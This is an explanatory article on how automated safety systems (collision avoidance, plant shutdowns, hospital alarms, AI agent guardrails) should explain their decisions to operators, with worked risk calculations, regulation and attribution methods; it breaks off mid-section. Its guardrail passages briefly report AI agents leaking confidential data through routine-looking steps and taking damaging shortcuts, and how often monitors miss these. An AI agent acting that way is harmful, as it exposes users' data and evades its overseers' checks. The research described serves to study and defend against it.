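# Explaining automated safety decisions to the people who operate the system

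## What is an automated safety decision, and what is its operator told?

An automated safety decision is a choice a technical system makes to prevent harm by stopping a machine, raising an alarm, or holding or blocking an action. Its operator is the person who works with the system in real time and can accept, override or investigate the decision. Designers commonly give the operator up to three things: the reasons for the decision, some measure of how uncertain the risk estimate is, and a statement of what would have changed the outcome. Explainable AI, a field with roots in the 1970s, works on producing such explanations. MYCIN, an early-1970s research program that diagnosed blood infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Many current systems have no such rules to list because they compute a score with a formula whose weights were learned from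 data.

### Four cases

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates the time left until the closest approach. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains in its TCAS booklet that the system divides the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed. Two aircraft five nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have 30 seconds. When the time gets short, the pilot hears "Traffic, traffic" and starts looking for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to fly at a certain vertical speed. This typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL (ACAS is the international name for such systems).

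In a refinery or chemical plant, the safety system acts directly on the machinery. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, following the industry standard IEC 61511, defines such a system as a combination of sensors, a logic solver that evaluates their signals, and "final elements" that carry out the shutdown. According to ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*, a vendor's introduction, the final element is normally a valve, and a complex site can have hundreds of these loops. Nobody has to approve the shutdown, and the operator learns of it after it has begun.

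A hospital deterioration alarm uses software to combine readings such as pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure into a score, and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score passes a set level. The alarm does not treat the patient, so any treatment depends on staff responding.

The newest of the four cases is the guardrail for an AI agent, a language model that uses tools such as a file system or an e-mail account on someone's behalf. The guardrail is a separate program that checks each action the agent proposes before it runs. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that returns PASS, HOLD or BLOCK. The paper's example of what it should catch is an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to the folder, which publishes confidential data even though each step looks routine.

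### Inputs, risk score, threshold, action

DreamGuard computes two risk scores from the user's task, the history of the run so far and the action the agent now proposes. The first estimates whether the proposed action would cause immediate harm, and the second combines that estimate with weaker warning signs that have built up over the run. Each score has its own decision threshold, the level at which the system acts. If the immediate score reaches its threshold, DreamGuard returns BLOCK. If only the combined score reaches its threshold, it returns HOLD, which interrupts the run for what Lin and colleagues call a conservative intervention. Otherwise the action goes ahead. When the intervention is a person reviewing the held action, that person is the operator.

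The developers set the guardrail's thresholds according to how many false alarms they will tolerate. They run the guardrail on tasks that they know to be safe, record the highest combined score in each run, and sort these maxima. If there are 99 safe runs and the developers will tolerate an alarm in about 5% of them, the HOLD threshold is the 95th-lowest maximum. This procedure doesn't measure how bad a leak would be, and how well it works depends on how closely the safe runs resemble the work the agent does later. Lin and colleagues found false alarms in 3.7% of safe runs held out from the benchmark that supplied the calibration data, but the same thresholds produced them in 29.4% of safe runs on a different benchmark, AgentDojo. An operator looking at a HOLD would want to know whether the agent's current work resembles the calibration runs.

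The risk score need not be a probability. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines at constant speed and alerts when the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance both fall below their thresholds. According to FAA slides from 2024, the distance thresholds are 0.2 to 1.1 nautical miles horizontally and 600 to 800 feet vertically, depending on altitude. TCAS uses a single best estimate of each position. Its successor, ACAS X, uses weighted possible positions, and Katz and colleagues attribute its better performance to this use of uncertainty. So the question "how sure is the system?" has a numerical answer only for some designs, whatever the display looks like.

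### What the operator can do

An operator can accept the decision, override it, investigate it, or wait. How many of these options are really open depends mostly on time.

A pilot has little choice about following a resolution advisory from TCAS, the aircraft's collision avoidance system. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires the crew to follow an advisory immediately, even against an air traffic controller's instruction, unless doing so would jeopardise the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. EUROCONTROL asks pilots to begin responding within five seconds, which leaves no time to investigate, and TCAS chooses the manoeuvre by projecting what would happen if the pilot reacted after a five-second delay. EUROCONTROL says that nobody can judge during the event whether an advisory was necessary, and that only later analysis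 of the data can settle it.

Following an advisory can be hard because many look unnecessary from the cockpit. EUROCONTROL found that in over two-thirds of European cases, the aircraft still had their standard separation when the advisory came. Pilots sometimes disregard an advisory because they believe they can see the other aircraft and judge that it will pass clear, but they may be looking at the wrong aircraft. The FAA records that in the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, pilots manoeuvred opposite to the advisory on their display. Doing nothing is also a decision, and under guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

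The pilot gets little explanation. The system gives a spoken instruction, shows which vertical speeds to fly and which to avoid, and marks the other aircraft's position with a red square, which at least identifies the threat. More explanation would probably not help a pilot who has five seconds to respond.

Operators of slower systems have more choice and can make more kinds of mistakes. "Override" can mean reversing a single decision by restarting one machine or letting one action through. The *Functional Safety Glossary* from Petro Solutions, a training firm, uses the word more broadly, grouping it with "bypass", "defeat" and "inhibit" as terms for preventing all or part of a plant's safety system from working. An operator who does that also removes the protection against the next hazard.

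The consequences of waiting depend on what the system has already done. After an automatic shutdown, the plant loses money while the operator thinks, but the hazard that triggered the shutdown should be under control. After a deterioration alarm, the patient is still as ill as before, because the alarm only alerts staff.

Accepting every decision is a poor policy when the system is often wrong. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested guardrails on sorting 324 proposed actions of computer-using agents into allowed, unrelated and unsafe. The best guardrail matched the human labels 79.9% of the time, so about one verdict in five was wrong. They also ran an agent through 45 complete tasks in which a tempting shortcut would cause damage. Without a guardrail, the agent finished 17 tasks (37.8%) unsafely. With the best guardrail, it finished 15 (33.3%) unsafely, and the share it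 finished safely did not change.

### Operator, developer, affected person

Developers and affected people also want explanations of automated decisions, but what suits them may not suit the operator. The developer builds the model, sets the threshold and can change both. The affected person is the person the system decides about, such as a loan applicant, and usually cannot change the system's action.

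An example in *Counterfactual Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) shows how far the interests of an explanation's readers diverge. Sokol and Flach trained a model on German credit data and generated explanations of its refusals. One applicant was refused £836, but the model would have accepted a request for up to £663, or one between £883 and £1,285. To the applicant, this is a useful tip to ask for more. To the developer, it is a sign that something is wrong with the model, because approval switches on, off and on again as the sum rises. Someone in the operator's position would have the narrower question of whether to let this refusal stand. Sokol and Flach treat fitting an explanation to its audience as an open problem, and the two readers they contrast are a loan applicant and a regulator, neither of whom has a machine standing idle while they decide.

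### A constructed example: the compressor

A constructed example makes the parts of a decision visible in numbers. The compressor is imaginary, and so are its weights and costs. A monitor reads the vibration and temperature of one of its bearings and estimates the risk that the bearing will fail within 24 hours:

log-odds of failure = −12 + 0.8 × vibration (mm/s) + 0.08 × temperature (°C)

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Modellers favour this scale because log-odds, like a weighted sum, can be any number, whereas a probability must be between 0 and 1.

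One afternoon the vibration is 6 mm/s and the temperature 75 °C. Then:

log-odds = −12 + 0.8 × 6 + 0.08 × 75 = −12 + 4.8 + 6 = −1.2

odds = e^(−1.2) ≈ 0.30

risk = 0.30 / (1 + 0.30) ≈ 0.23

The threshold comes from the costs of stopping and of failure. Stopping the compressor costs 10,000 in lost production, whether or not the bearing was about to fail, and a failure costs 100,000. If the risk of failure is p, letting the compressor run has an expected cost of 100,000 × p. This equals the cost of stopping at p = 0.10, so the monitor stops the compressor whenever the estimated risk is above 0.10, as it does at 0.23.

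(The bookkeeping matters a little. Someone who counts the 10,000 only when the stop proves unneeded compares 10,000 × (1 − p) with 100,000 × p, and gets a threshold of 0.091. The example keeps to 0.10. Both versions assume that a stop always prevents the failure.)

Suppose the monitor's figure is right and the same readings turn up on 100 occasions. Stopping the machine every time would cost 1,000,000, and letting it run every time would cost about 2,300,000, so stopping is the better policy. But the bearing would have survived the day on about 77 of those occasions. An operator who judges the monitor by how often a stop was needed will conclude that it is usually wrong and will be tempted to override it.

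### Three questions and their vocabulary

When the compressor stops, the operator can ask why, how certain the estimate is, and what would have changed the decision. Each question involves some technical terms.

The answer to "why" is a stated reason, the factor or rule that an explanation gives for the decision. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the decision. "High vibration and a hot bearing" is faithful here because the formula has no other inputs. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. "Low oil pressure" might convince an experienced mechanic, but it would be unfaithful because this monitor has no oil sensor.

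"How sure" is a question about the 0.23, which is an estimate and could be wrong. A posterior distribution gives the probabilities of the possible values of an unknown quantity, given the data. Suppose a shutdown valve has stuck in 2 of 100 tests, and every failure rate seemed equally likely before the tests. Most of the posterior probability is then on rates of a few per cent, and almost none is on rates above 10%. A credible interval is a range that contains the unknown quantity with a stated probability, given the model, the prior assumptions and the data. For the valve, the 95% credible interval is roughly 0.6% to 7%.

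Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the compressor monitor is well calibrated, then of 100 occasions on which it gives a risk of 0.23, about 23 would end in a failure within the day. This is hard to check because the monitor stops the machine on every one of those occasions, so nobody can observe how many would have ended in a failure.

A counterfactual explanation answers the last question by stating how the input would have had to differ for the system to decide otherwise. Sokol and Flach use a fixed sentence pattern that gives the actual prediction, a small change to the inputs, and the prediction that would have followed. For the compressor, the explanation would be: "The monitor stopped the machine. If the vibration had been 4.7 mm/s instead of 6 mm/s, at the same temperature, the monitor would have let the machine run." The monitor would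 also have let it run at 62 °C with the original vibration, since either change lowers the estimated risk to 0.096.

Sokol and Flach warn that such statements hold only for the case at hand and are not causal. The second warning matters to an operator because, in the temperature version, someone could point a fan at the sensor until it reads 62 °C. The monitor would then allow a restart, even though the bearing was in the same condition as before.

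## What must an explanation to an operator contain?

An operator who receives an automated decision has to accept it, override it, investigate it or wait. A piece of information belongs in the explanation if it could change which of these the operator chooses. Decision theorists use this test to calculate the value of information, and the compressor example is simple enough for us to calculate it.

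At the estimated risk of 0.23, leaving the compressor off costs 10,000 and restarting it has an expected cost of 23,000, assuming for simplicity that an immediate restart saves the whole 10,000. An operator who knows nothing more should therefore accept the stop. Now suppose an inspection could show whether the bearing would fail within the day. In 23% of cases it would find a failing bearing, and the operator would leave the compressor off and lose 10,000. In the other 77% the operator would restart it and lose nothing. The expected cost falls to 0.23 × 10,000 = 2,300, so the inspection is worth up to 7,700. The operator should inspect first if the inspection costs less than that, including lost production.

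Learning that the true risk is 0.30 rather than 0.23 would not help this operator today, because stopping is right at either value. A reading of 4.5 mm/s from a second vibration sensor could change the decision. With that value in the formula, the log-odds are −12 + 3.6 + 6 = −2.4 and the risk is 0.083, which is below the threshold of 0.10. The operator now has a reason to find out which sensor is wrong.

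A designer has to choose what the display shows long before a stop happens, so they can't apply the test case by case. They have to consider all the stops that might occur, especially the mistaken ones. Every extra item also takes the operator time to read.

### Why this rather than that

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. *Explainable AI* (2017), a paper urging computer scientists to use what social scientists know about explanation, puts the question in the form "Why P rather than Q?" P is what happened, and Q, the foil, is what the questioner expected but often doesn't state.

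The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in 1990 that a good answer to "why P rather than Q?" gives a difference between the history of P and the history of Q. In one of his examples, a taste for modern plays doesn't explain why he went out one evening, but it does explain why he saw a modern play rather than an older one. Lipton thought such questions were often easier to answer than a plain "why", because the explainer needs to give only the difference, not all the causes.

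The choice of foil can change the answer. Suppose the compressor's bearing was at 4 mm/s and 75 °C that morning, which the formula turns into a risk of 0.057. The machine stopped now rather than in the morning because of vibration, since the temperature hasn't changed. Suppose also that an identical compressor next to it is still running at 6 mm/s and 60 °C, with a risk of 0.083. This machine stopped rather than its twin because of temperature, since the two vibrate equally. Both answers are correct, but they may lead a mechanic to check different parts of the machine. A display that shows "main cause: vibration" relies on a foil without identifying it.

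Sometimes the foil, the alternative the operator asks about, was ruled out by the system's design rather than by a sensor reading. If the operator asks why the monitor stopped the machine rather than just sounding an alarm, the answer is that its designers didn't give it an alarm.

Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017; journal version 2019) brought this work from philosophy and psychology to a wide audience in explainable AI. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) lists two more of Miller's findings: people select one or two causes instead of giving them all, and they explain in conversation, taking into account what the listener already understands.

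These findings describe ordinary explanation, and a safety display shouldn't copy all of them. Leaving out a second cause is harmless between friends, but it could do harm when a bearing is both hot and vibrating, and any screen has room for both readings. An explanation of a model with 200 inputs has to be selective, and there the designer needs a sensible default foil, which is the alternative that the explanation compares the decision with. For an operator, this is usually what the machine would otherwise have done, such as continue running.

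### Goals, reasoning and projection

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory approached the question from the operator's side in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). They started from Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is going on, understands what it means and projects what will happen next. Their model has three matching levels of information about an automated agent:

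- Level 1 gives the agent's goals and its current or planned actions.
- Level 2 gives its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 gives the outcomes it projects and how uncertain they are.

For the compressor, the operator learns at level 1 that the monitor has stopped the machine to prevent a bearing failure. Level 2 adds that a vibration of 6 mm/s and a temperature of 75 °C put the risk above the threshold. At level 3, the operator learns that about 23 in 100 such bearings would fail within a day if the machine kept running, and how far to trust that figure.

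Mercado and colleagues tested the levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup for each mission. Each participant did three blocks of eight missions. The display showed only level 1 in one block, added the reasoning in another, and added the reasoning, projections and uncertainty in a third. In every block, outside information such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent made the first choice wrong in three of the eight missions, so a participant who always accepted it would have been right in 15 of the 24 missions.

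Performance rose with each level of transparency, as did trust in the agent and its perceived usability. Workload and response times did not go up. That is encouraging, but each display kept everything from the one before, so the experiment can't show whether uncertainty helps an operator who hasn't seen the reasons. The agent also failed far more often than one would tolerate in a shutdown system, and participants may have been on their guard. (Other experiments on whether explanations improve decisions have had mixed results.)

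For a designer, the most useful detail is that the agent failed because it lacked information that the participants had. An operator can catch that kind of error only by knowing what information went into the recommendation, and so noticing what was missing. The compressor monitor, for example, has no record of maintenance. If a fitter remounted the vibration sensor an hour ago, the operator may know, but the monitor can't take it into account. If the screen shows "Based on vibration and temperature only", the operator can see that the recommendation doesn't reflect the fitter's work.

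*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes studies in which air traffic controllers judged the transparency of two agents that propose clearances, the instructions controllers give to aircraft. One agent, Hawk, follows rules, and the other, Falcon, searches for the best plan. Falcon's display colours the relevant aircraft, draws its plan as lines and lists current and recent clearances in a scrolling panel, so the controller can compare the plan with the traffic before passing on a clearance. The paper also examines the shared working habits controllers use to make sense of what an agent does, because an explanation that ignores those habits may mean little to them.

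### The European aviation regulator's objectives

Issue 2 of a concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024 by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, gives one of the more detailed official accounts of what explanation an operator should get. The paper is non-binding guidance written in preparation for rules. It separates the explanations that engineers and investigators need from "operational explainability", which is for the end user (a pilot, an air traffic controller or a maintenance engineer). Ten objectives, numbered EXP-10 to EXP-19, cover operational explainability.

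Under EXP-10, the applicant, the company seeking approval, should work out what explanation each task-relevant output needs. How much is needed depends on who has the authority. EASA asks for nothing new when the system only improves what a person perceives. Explanation is needed when the system helps someone choose, and also when it acts alone but a person can still override it. EASA sees no such need for fully autonomous systems, which have no end user.

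EXP-11 requires an explanation to have a clear and unambiguous form. The user must perceive it correctly, understand it in the middle of the task and be able to act on it.

EXP-12 is the objective closest to the test of usefulness at the start of this section. An explanation is relevant if its receiver can use it to judge whether the decision was appropriate. EASA suggests six things it might contain:

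- the goal of the action
- the assumptions and context of the system's training
- its usual way of reasoning, including the weight it gives to each factor
- the features of the situation it selected and analysed
- any trade-off it made, for instance between risk and cost
- the sources of its data

The paper illustrates the last item with two pilots assessing the weather. Weather data can come from several sources that differ in their values and reliability, so each pilot needs to know which source the other used. The same applies when a pilot works with a machine.

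None of the six covers what would have changed the outcome. The closest thing is in a separate part of the paper, on human-AI teaming. When the system's solution differs from the user's in a complex situation, EASA wants the system to propose alternatives, give their consequences in terms such as time, workload and miles flown, and make the reasons available. This is a contrastive explanation, which uses the user's own plan as the point of comparison, but unfortunately EASA confines it to teaming.

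EXP-13 deals with the level of detail in an explanation, and EXP-14 lets the user adjust it where the system has that capability. EASA seems right that experts need less detail than novices, and that urgent situations need shorter explanations than quiet ones. EASA also suggests that a user who trusts the system may accept fewer details, while a doubtful one may want more. This plausibly describes what users ask for, but it is a risky way to decide what to give them, because a user who trusts a faulty system has the greatest need to see the details. An explanation that warns of a malfunction is still a good one even though, as EASA observes, it will not increase trust in the system.

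Under EXP-15 and EXP-16, the applicant must decide when each explanation becomes available, and the user must be able to ask for more. For EASA, explanation begins before the operation, with training. A pilot who has learned how a system works can later explain its behaviour themselves, which EASA calls "latent explainability". During the operation, the system should give information before an action that affects the conduct of the flight. If software could lower the landing gear, for example, it should warn the crew first, because the gear changes how the aircraft performs and the change could startle them. During the action, the system should explain decisions with long-term effects. Afterwards, it may explain on request or to update the user's picture of the situation.

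EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation when the situation is time-critical. For example, a pilot may have five seconds to follow a collision-avoidance advisory, so everything the pilot knows about the reasons for it must come from training. But the compressor's operator has time to read an explanation, because the machine has already stopped.

Under EXP-17, the applicant should ensure that the explanation is valid. Unlike EXP-11 to EXP-16, EXP-17 comes with no suggested means of compliance. This is a serious gap, because an explanation that misstates what the system did will mislead the operator more if it is clear, relevant and well timed than if it is muddled, and because proving validity takes tests like those described in a later section.

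EXP-18 and EXP-19 are about the system's limits. Developers declare an operational design domain, the range of conditions for which they built and tested the model. Software then checks whether the current inputs are inside it and whether confidence in the output is high enough. EXP-18 requires the user's training and instructions to include procedures for handling what these checks may report. EXP-19 requires that the user receive information about unsafe operating conditions early enough to correct them. For the compressor, this might be a notice that the bearing is hotter than any in the data the formula is based on. The notice wouldn't explain the stop, but the operator would know from it not to rely on the 0.23.

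### From guidance to rules

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU's AI Act. Like Issue 2, they cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and human factors remain one of the main subjects. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, EASA calls operational explainability a key element of the proposal, meant to ensure that operators understand a system's limitations and can intervene safely. The proposal also rules out, for now, safety-related systems that keep learning in service. This helps with latent explainability because what a pilot learned in training stays true until the next documented update.

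The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants more. It told Halldale that systems whose decision-making nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for aircraft, and that rules shouldn't grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. The association also worries that a system may invent a solution at the edge of its design domain without disclosing this to the user. EXP-19 is meant to cover this case.

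The proposal was still unfinished in September 2026. Public comments had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

EASA released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to its announcement (EASA, 2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), symbolic AI (reasoning over explicit knowledge) and advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a personal essay on the opening chapters, reports that the proposed issue still separates explanations for users from those for engineers. The essay also describes a new form of supervision in which a remote person steps in only when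 the system raises an alert. That person hasn't been watching, so the alert would have to explain the situation as well as the reason for the alert.

EASA (2026) still listed both documents as proposals in a paper for a regulators' conference in September 2026. EASA asked for explanations suited to the safety and operational context, and warned that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

### What the AI Act requires for the people who oversee

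The main requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and systems used for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring. A monitor like the compressor's could fall under the Act if it protected a gas network and counted as an AI system.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's accuracy, its limitations, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could be dangerous and the measures for human oversight. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to explain its output "where applicable". On a plain reading, then, Article 13 doesn't demand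 a separate explanation for every decision. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) suggests that a deployer could use the provider's information to write explanations for end users.

Article 14 is about the people who do the overseeing, and it comes much closer to the operator's choice. The provider must enable them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

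- understand the system's capacities and limits and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or disregard, override or reverse it
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt

The Act gives operators the power to override the system but does not specify what they must know to use that power well. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, concludes that useful general criteria are inherently hard to write because the systems vary so widely. It recommends defining at least the main categories of information. Standards bodies are working on the details, and VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, points to a draft European standard on transparency, prEN 18229-2.

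The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Commission originally expected them to start on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, depending on the type of system. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to the uses that the Act lists, including gas networks, and the later one to AI in products already subject to EU safety law. Aviation has separate rules, which EASA is writing.

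### What affected persons may demand

The people an automated system makes decisions about have other rights, some of which are already in force. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a person subject to a significant, fully automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU Court of Justice interpreted those words on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles by which the company had actually used her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The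 Court thought it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people seriously affected by a deployer's decision a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the decision's main elements and the part a high-risk system played in it. This right excludes critical infrastructure. A household that loses its heating because an automatic system shut down a gas compressor therefore has no claim under Article 86, although Article 14 covers the operator at the compressor.

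The phone customer wants to check the data and contest the refusal, and can take weeks to do so. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, therefore includes explanations of who is responsible and whether the system is fair. An operator with a stopped machine can leave both for later. Unlike the customer, the operator needs to know the present state of the equipment and the consequences of each possible next action.

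### The contents, and what "high failure risk" leaves out

| Content | What the operator uses it for | For the compressor |
|---|---|---|
| What the system has done | Accept, or deal at once with side effects of the stop | The machine is off |
| The harm, its time frame and the stakes | Accept or override | Bearing failure within 24 hours; 100,000 against 10,000 for the stop |
| The estimated risk beside the threshold | Accept or override | 0.23 against 0.10 |
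| The inputs, compared with a normal or earlier state | Investigate: where to look | 6 mm/s, up from 4 this morning; 75 °C, unchanged |
| What would have changed the decision | Investigate: how large a sensor error would matter | 4.7 mm/s at the same temperature |
| The uncertainty of the estimate | Investigate, or wait for more data | A range around 0.23, and whether it extends below 0.10 |
| What the system can't observe | Override or accept on the operator's own knowledge | No oil sensor and no maintenance record |
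| Whether conditions are within the tested range | Investigate, or stop relying on the estimate | Whether the data behind the formula include bearings this hot |
| What an override switches off | Override without losing other protection | Whether the monitor stays active after a restart |

A display that reads "high failure risk" gives only part of the second row, leaving out the bearing and the 24 hours. "High" could mean a probability of 0.11 or 0.90, but the expected cost of a restart is 11,000 in the first case, barely more than the stop, and 90,000 in the second. The operator also can't tell which sensor to check or whether an error of 1.3 mm/s would reverse the decision, so they can obey or ignore the warning but not investigate it.

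A fuller message still fits on a small screen: "Compressor stopped. Estimated risk of bearing failure within 24 hours: 23% (limit 10%). Vibration 6 mm/s, up from 4 this morning. Temperature 75 °C, unchanged. Would have kept running at 4.7 mm/s. Oil pressure and maintenance not considered." The remaining rows can go behind a button, as EXP-16 allows, except for a warning that the machine is outside its tested range. That warning belongs at the top because it affects how the operator should read every number below it.

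## How are stated reasons produced?

The compressor's screen has room for both of the monitor's inputs, but when a model has 200 inputs, the display needs a method for selecting which ones to name as the reason. Four common methods are a trace of the rule that fired, the contributions to a linear score, a feature attribution for a complex model, and a rationale written by a language model. If the reason is a step the system actually carried out, the display can take it directly from the computation. Otherwise, separate software has to reconstruct a reason afterwards by testing how the system responds to various inputs.

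### Rule traces

Suppose a simpler protection system stopped the compressor whenever vibration exceeded 7 mm/s or temperature exceeded 90 °C. After a stop, the display could show "Vibration above 7 mm/s" because the software had just found that condition to be true. The software takes this reason directly from the computation that triggered the stop, as MYCIN did with its lists of rules.

The trace is faithful, but it doesn't show why the engineers chose 7 mm/s or whether the sensor works. If both conditions become true at once, the display may show only the one the software checks first. A guardrail with a learned score can also produce a short trace. For example, DreamGuard could report which of its two thresholds a proposed action reached, but not why the score was so high.

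Some software produces rules for systems that have none. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes one such method, Anchors. An anchor is a set of conditions under which the system's decision almost always stays the same for inputs near the actual one. For the compressor monitor, "vibration at least 5.5 mm/s and temperature at least 70 °C" is an anchor, since the monitor stops the machine whenever both hold. On a screen it would look like a rule trace, but the monitor contains no such rule. The monitor also stops the machine at 5 mm/s and 75 °C, where the risk is 0.12. An operator who mistook the anchor for the monitor's own logic would expect the machine to keep running at those readings.

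### Contributions to a linear score

The monitor adds up weighted readings, so the display can take each reading's contribution directly from the sum. Each contribution is measured from a starting point, called the baseline. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) use an input's average as its baseline, so its contribution to a linear score is its weight times the difference between its value and that average, assuming that the inputs vary independently. Other baselines are possible.

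Against a baseline of 3 mm/s and 60 °C, the contributions to the log-odds are:

vibration: 0.8 × (6 − 3) = 2.4

temperature: 0.08 × (75 − 60) = 1.2

Against a baseline of 5 mm/s and 60 °C, they are:

vibration: 0.8 × (6 − 5) = 0.8

temperature: 0.08 × (75 − 60) = 1.2

The log-odds are −4.8 at 3 mm/s and 60 °C, and −3.2 at 5 mm/s and 60 °C. Adding each set of contributions to its starting value gives −1.2, which is what the monitor computed. The model, the readings and the decision are the same in both cases, but the main reason is vibration in one and temperature in the other.

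Either baseline could be sensible. Perhaps 3 mm/s is typical of a new machine and 5 mm/s is this machine's average over the past month. A mechanic who wants to know how the bearing differs from a healthy one needs the new machine as the baseline, while one who wants to know what changed this week needs the monthly average. But if vibration rises slowly over a year, the monthly average rises too, and the display may never name vibration as the main reason.

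An explanation that leaves out the baseline still depends on one. Comparing the terms in the monitor's formula, 4.8 for vibration and 6 for temperature, amounts to comparing the bearing with one at 0 mm/s and 0 °C. This makes temperature seem like the main reason, but 0 °C is the freezing point of water, which has nothing to do with bearings. If the engineers rewrote the formula in kelvins and adjusted the constant to keep every risk the same, the temperature term would be almost 28.

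A stated reason needs a comparison case, just as a "why" question needs an alternative to contrast with. For example, a mechanic can check the reason "Mainly vibration, compared with a new machine at 3 mm/s and 60 °C".

### Shapley values

Many models don't simply add up their inputs, and then an input's contribution depends on what the other inputs are. The compressor shows this as soon as the operator wants contributions to the risk instead of the log-odds. With the baseline at 3 mm/s and 60 °C, the risk is:

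- 0.008 at the baseline
- 0.083 with only vibration raised to its actual value
- 0.027 with only temperature raised
- 0.231 with both raised

If vibration goes up first, it adds 0.075 and temperature then adds 0.148. If temperature goes up first, it adds 0.019 and vibration then adds 0.204. The Shapley value averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. Here it gives vibration about 0.14 and temperature about 0.08, which add up to the rise of 0.22.

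The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players of a game. For input i, it is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ is the contribution of input i.
- d is the number of inputs.
- S is a group of inputs that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and the sum Σ runs over all such groups, including the empty one.
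- v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the others are "absent", which here means set to the baseline.
- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is therefore what input i adds once the group S is in place.
- The fraction with factorials is the probability that, in a random order of all the inputs, exactly the members of S come before i.

With two inputs, each fraction is 1/2, which gives the simple average above.

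The formula is appealing because it is provably the only way to divide the credit that meets four conditions: the contributions add up to the total change, interchangeable inputs get equal shares, an input that never changes the output gets nothing, and the contributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the contributions for each. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out the proof, which does not determine which baseline to use. The survey gives the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Each input gets half the credit against a baseline of (0, 0), but the second gets all of it against (1, 0), because only the second has changed.

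An exact calculation needs the output for every group of inputs, or about a million groups for 20 inputs. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP methods make this manageable. KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of groups, and the later TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute them exactly.

For the compressor's log-odds, Shapley values equal the contributions in the sum, so the display can still take them directly from the sum. For a complex model, they are a reconstruction. After the model runs once on the actual readings, the software calculates them by running it many more times on combinations of readings that never occurred.

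### The local surrogate in LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced another reconstruction, Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME). It fits a simple model, the surrogate, to the complex one in the neighbourhood of a single input. Of all the simple models g in some family, LIME picks the one that minimises:

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the complex model and x is the input to explain. πₓ weights each sample more heavily the closer it is to x. L measures how badly g matches f on the weighted samples, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity, for example by limiting how many inputs g may use.

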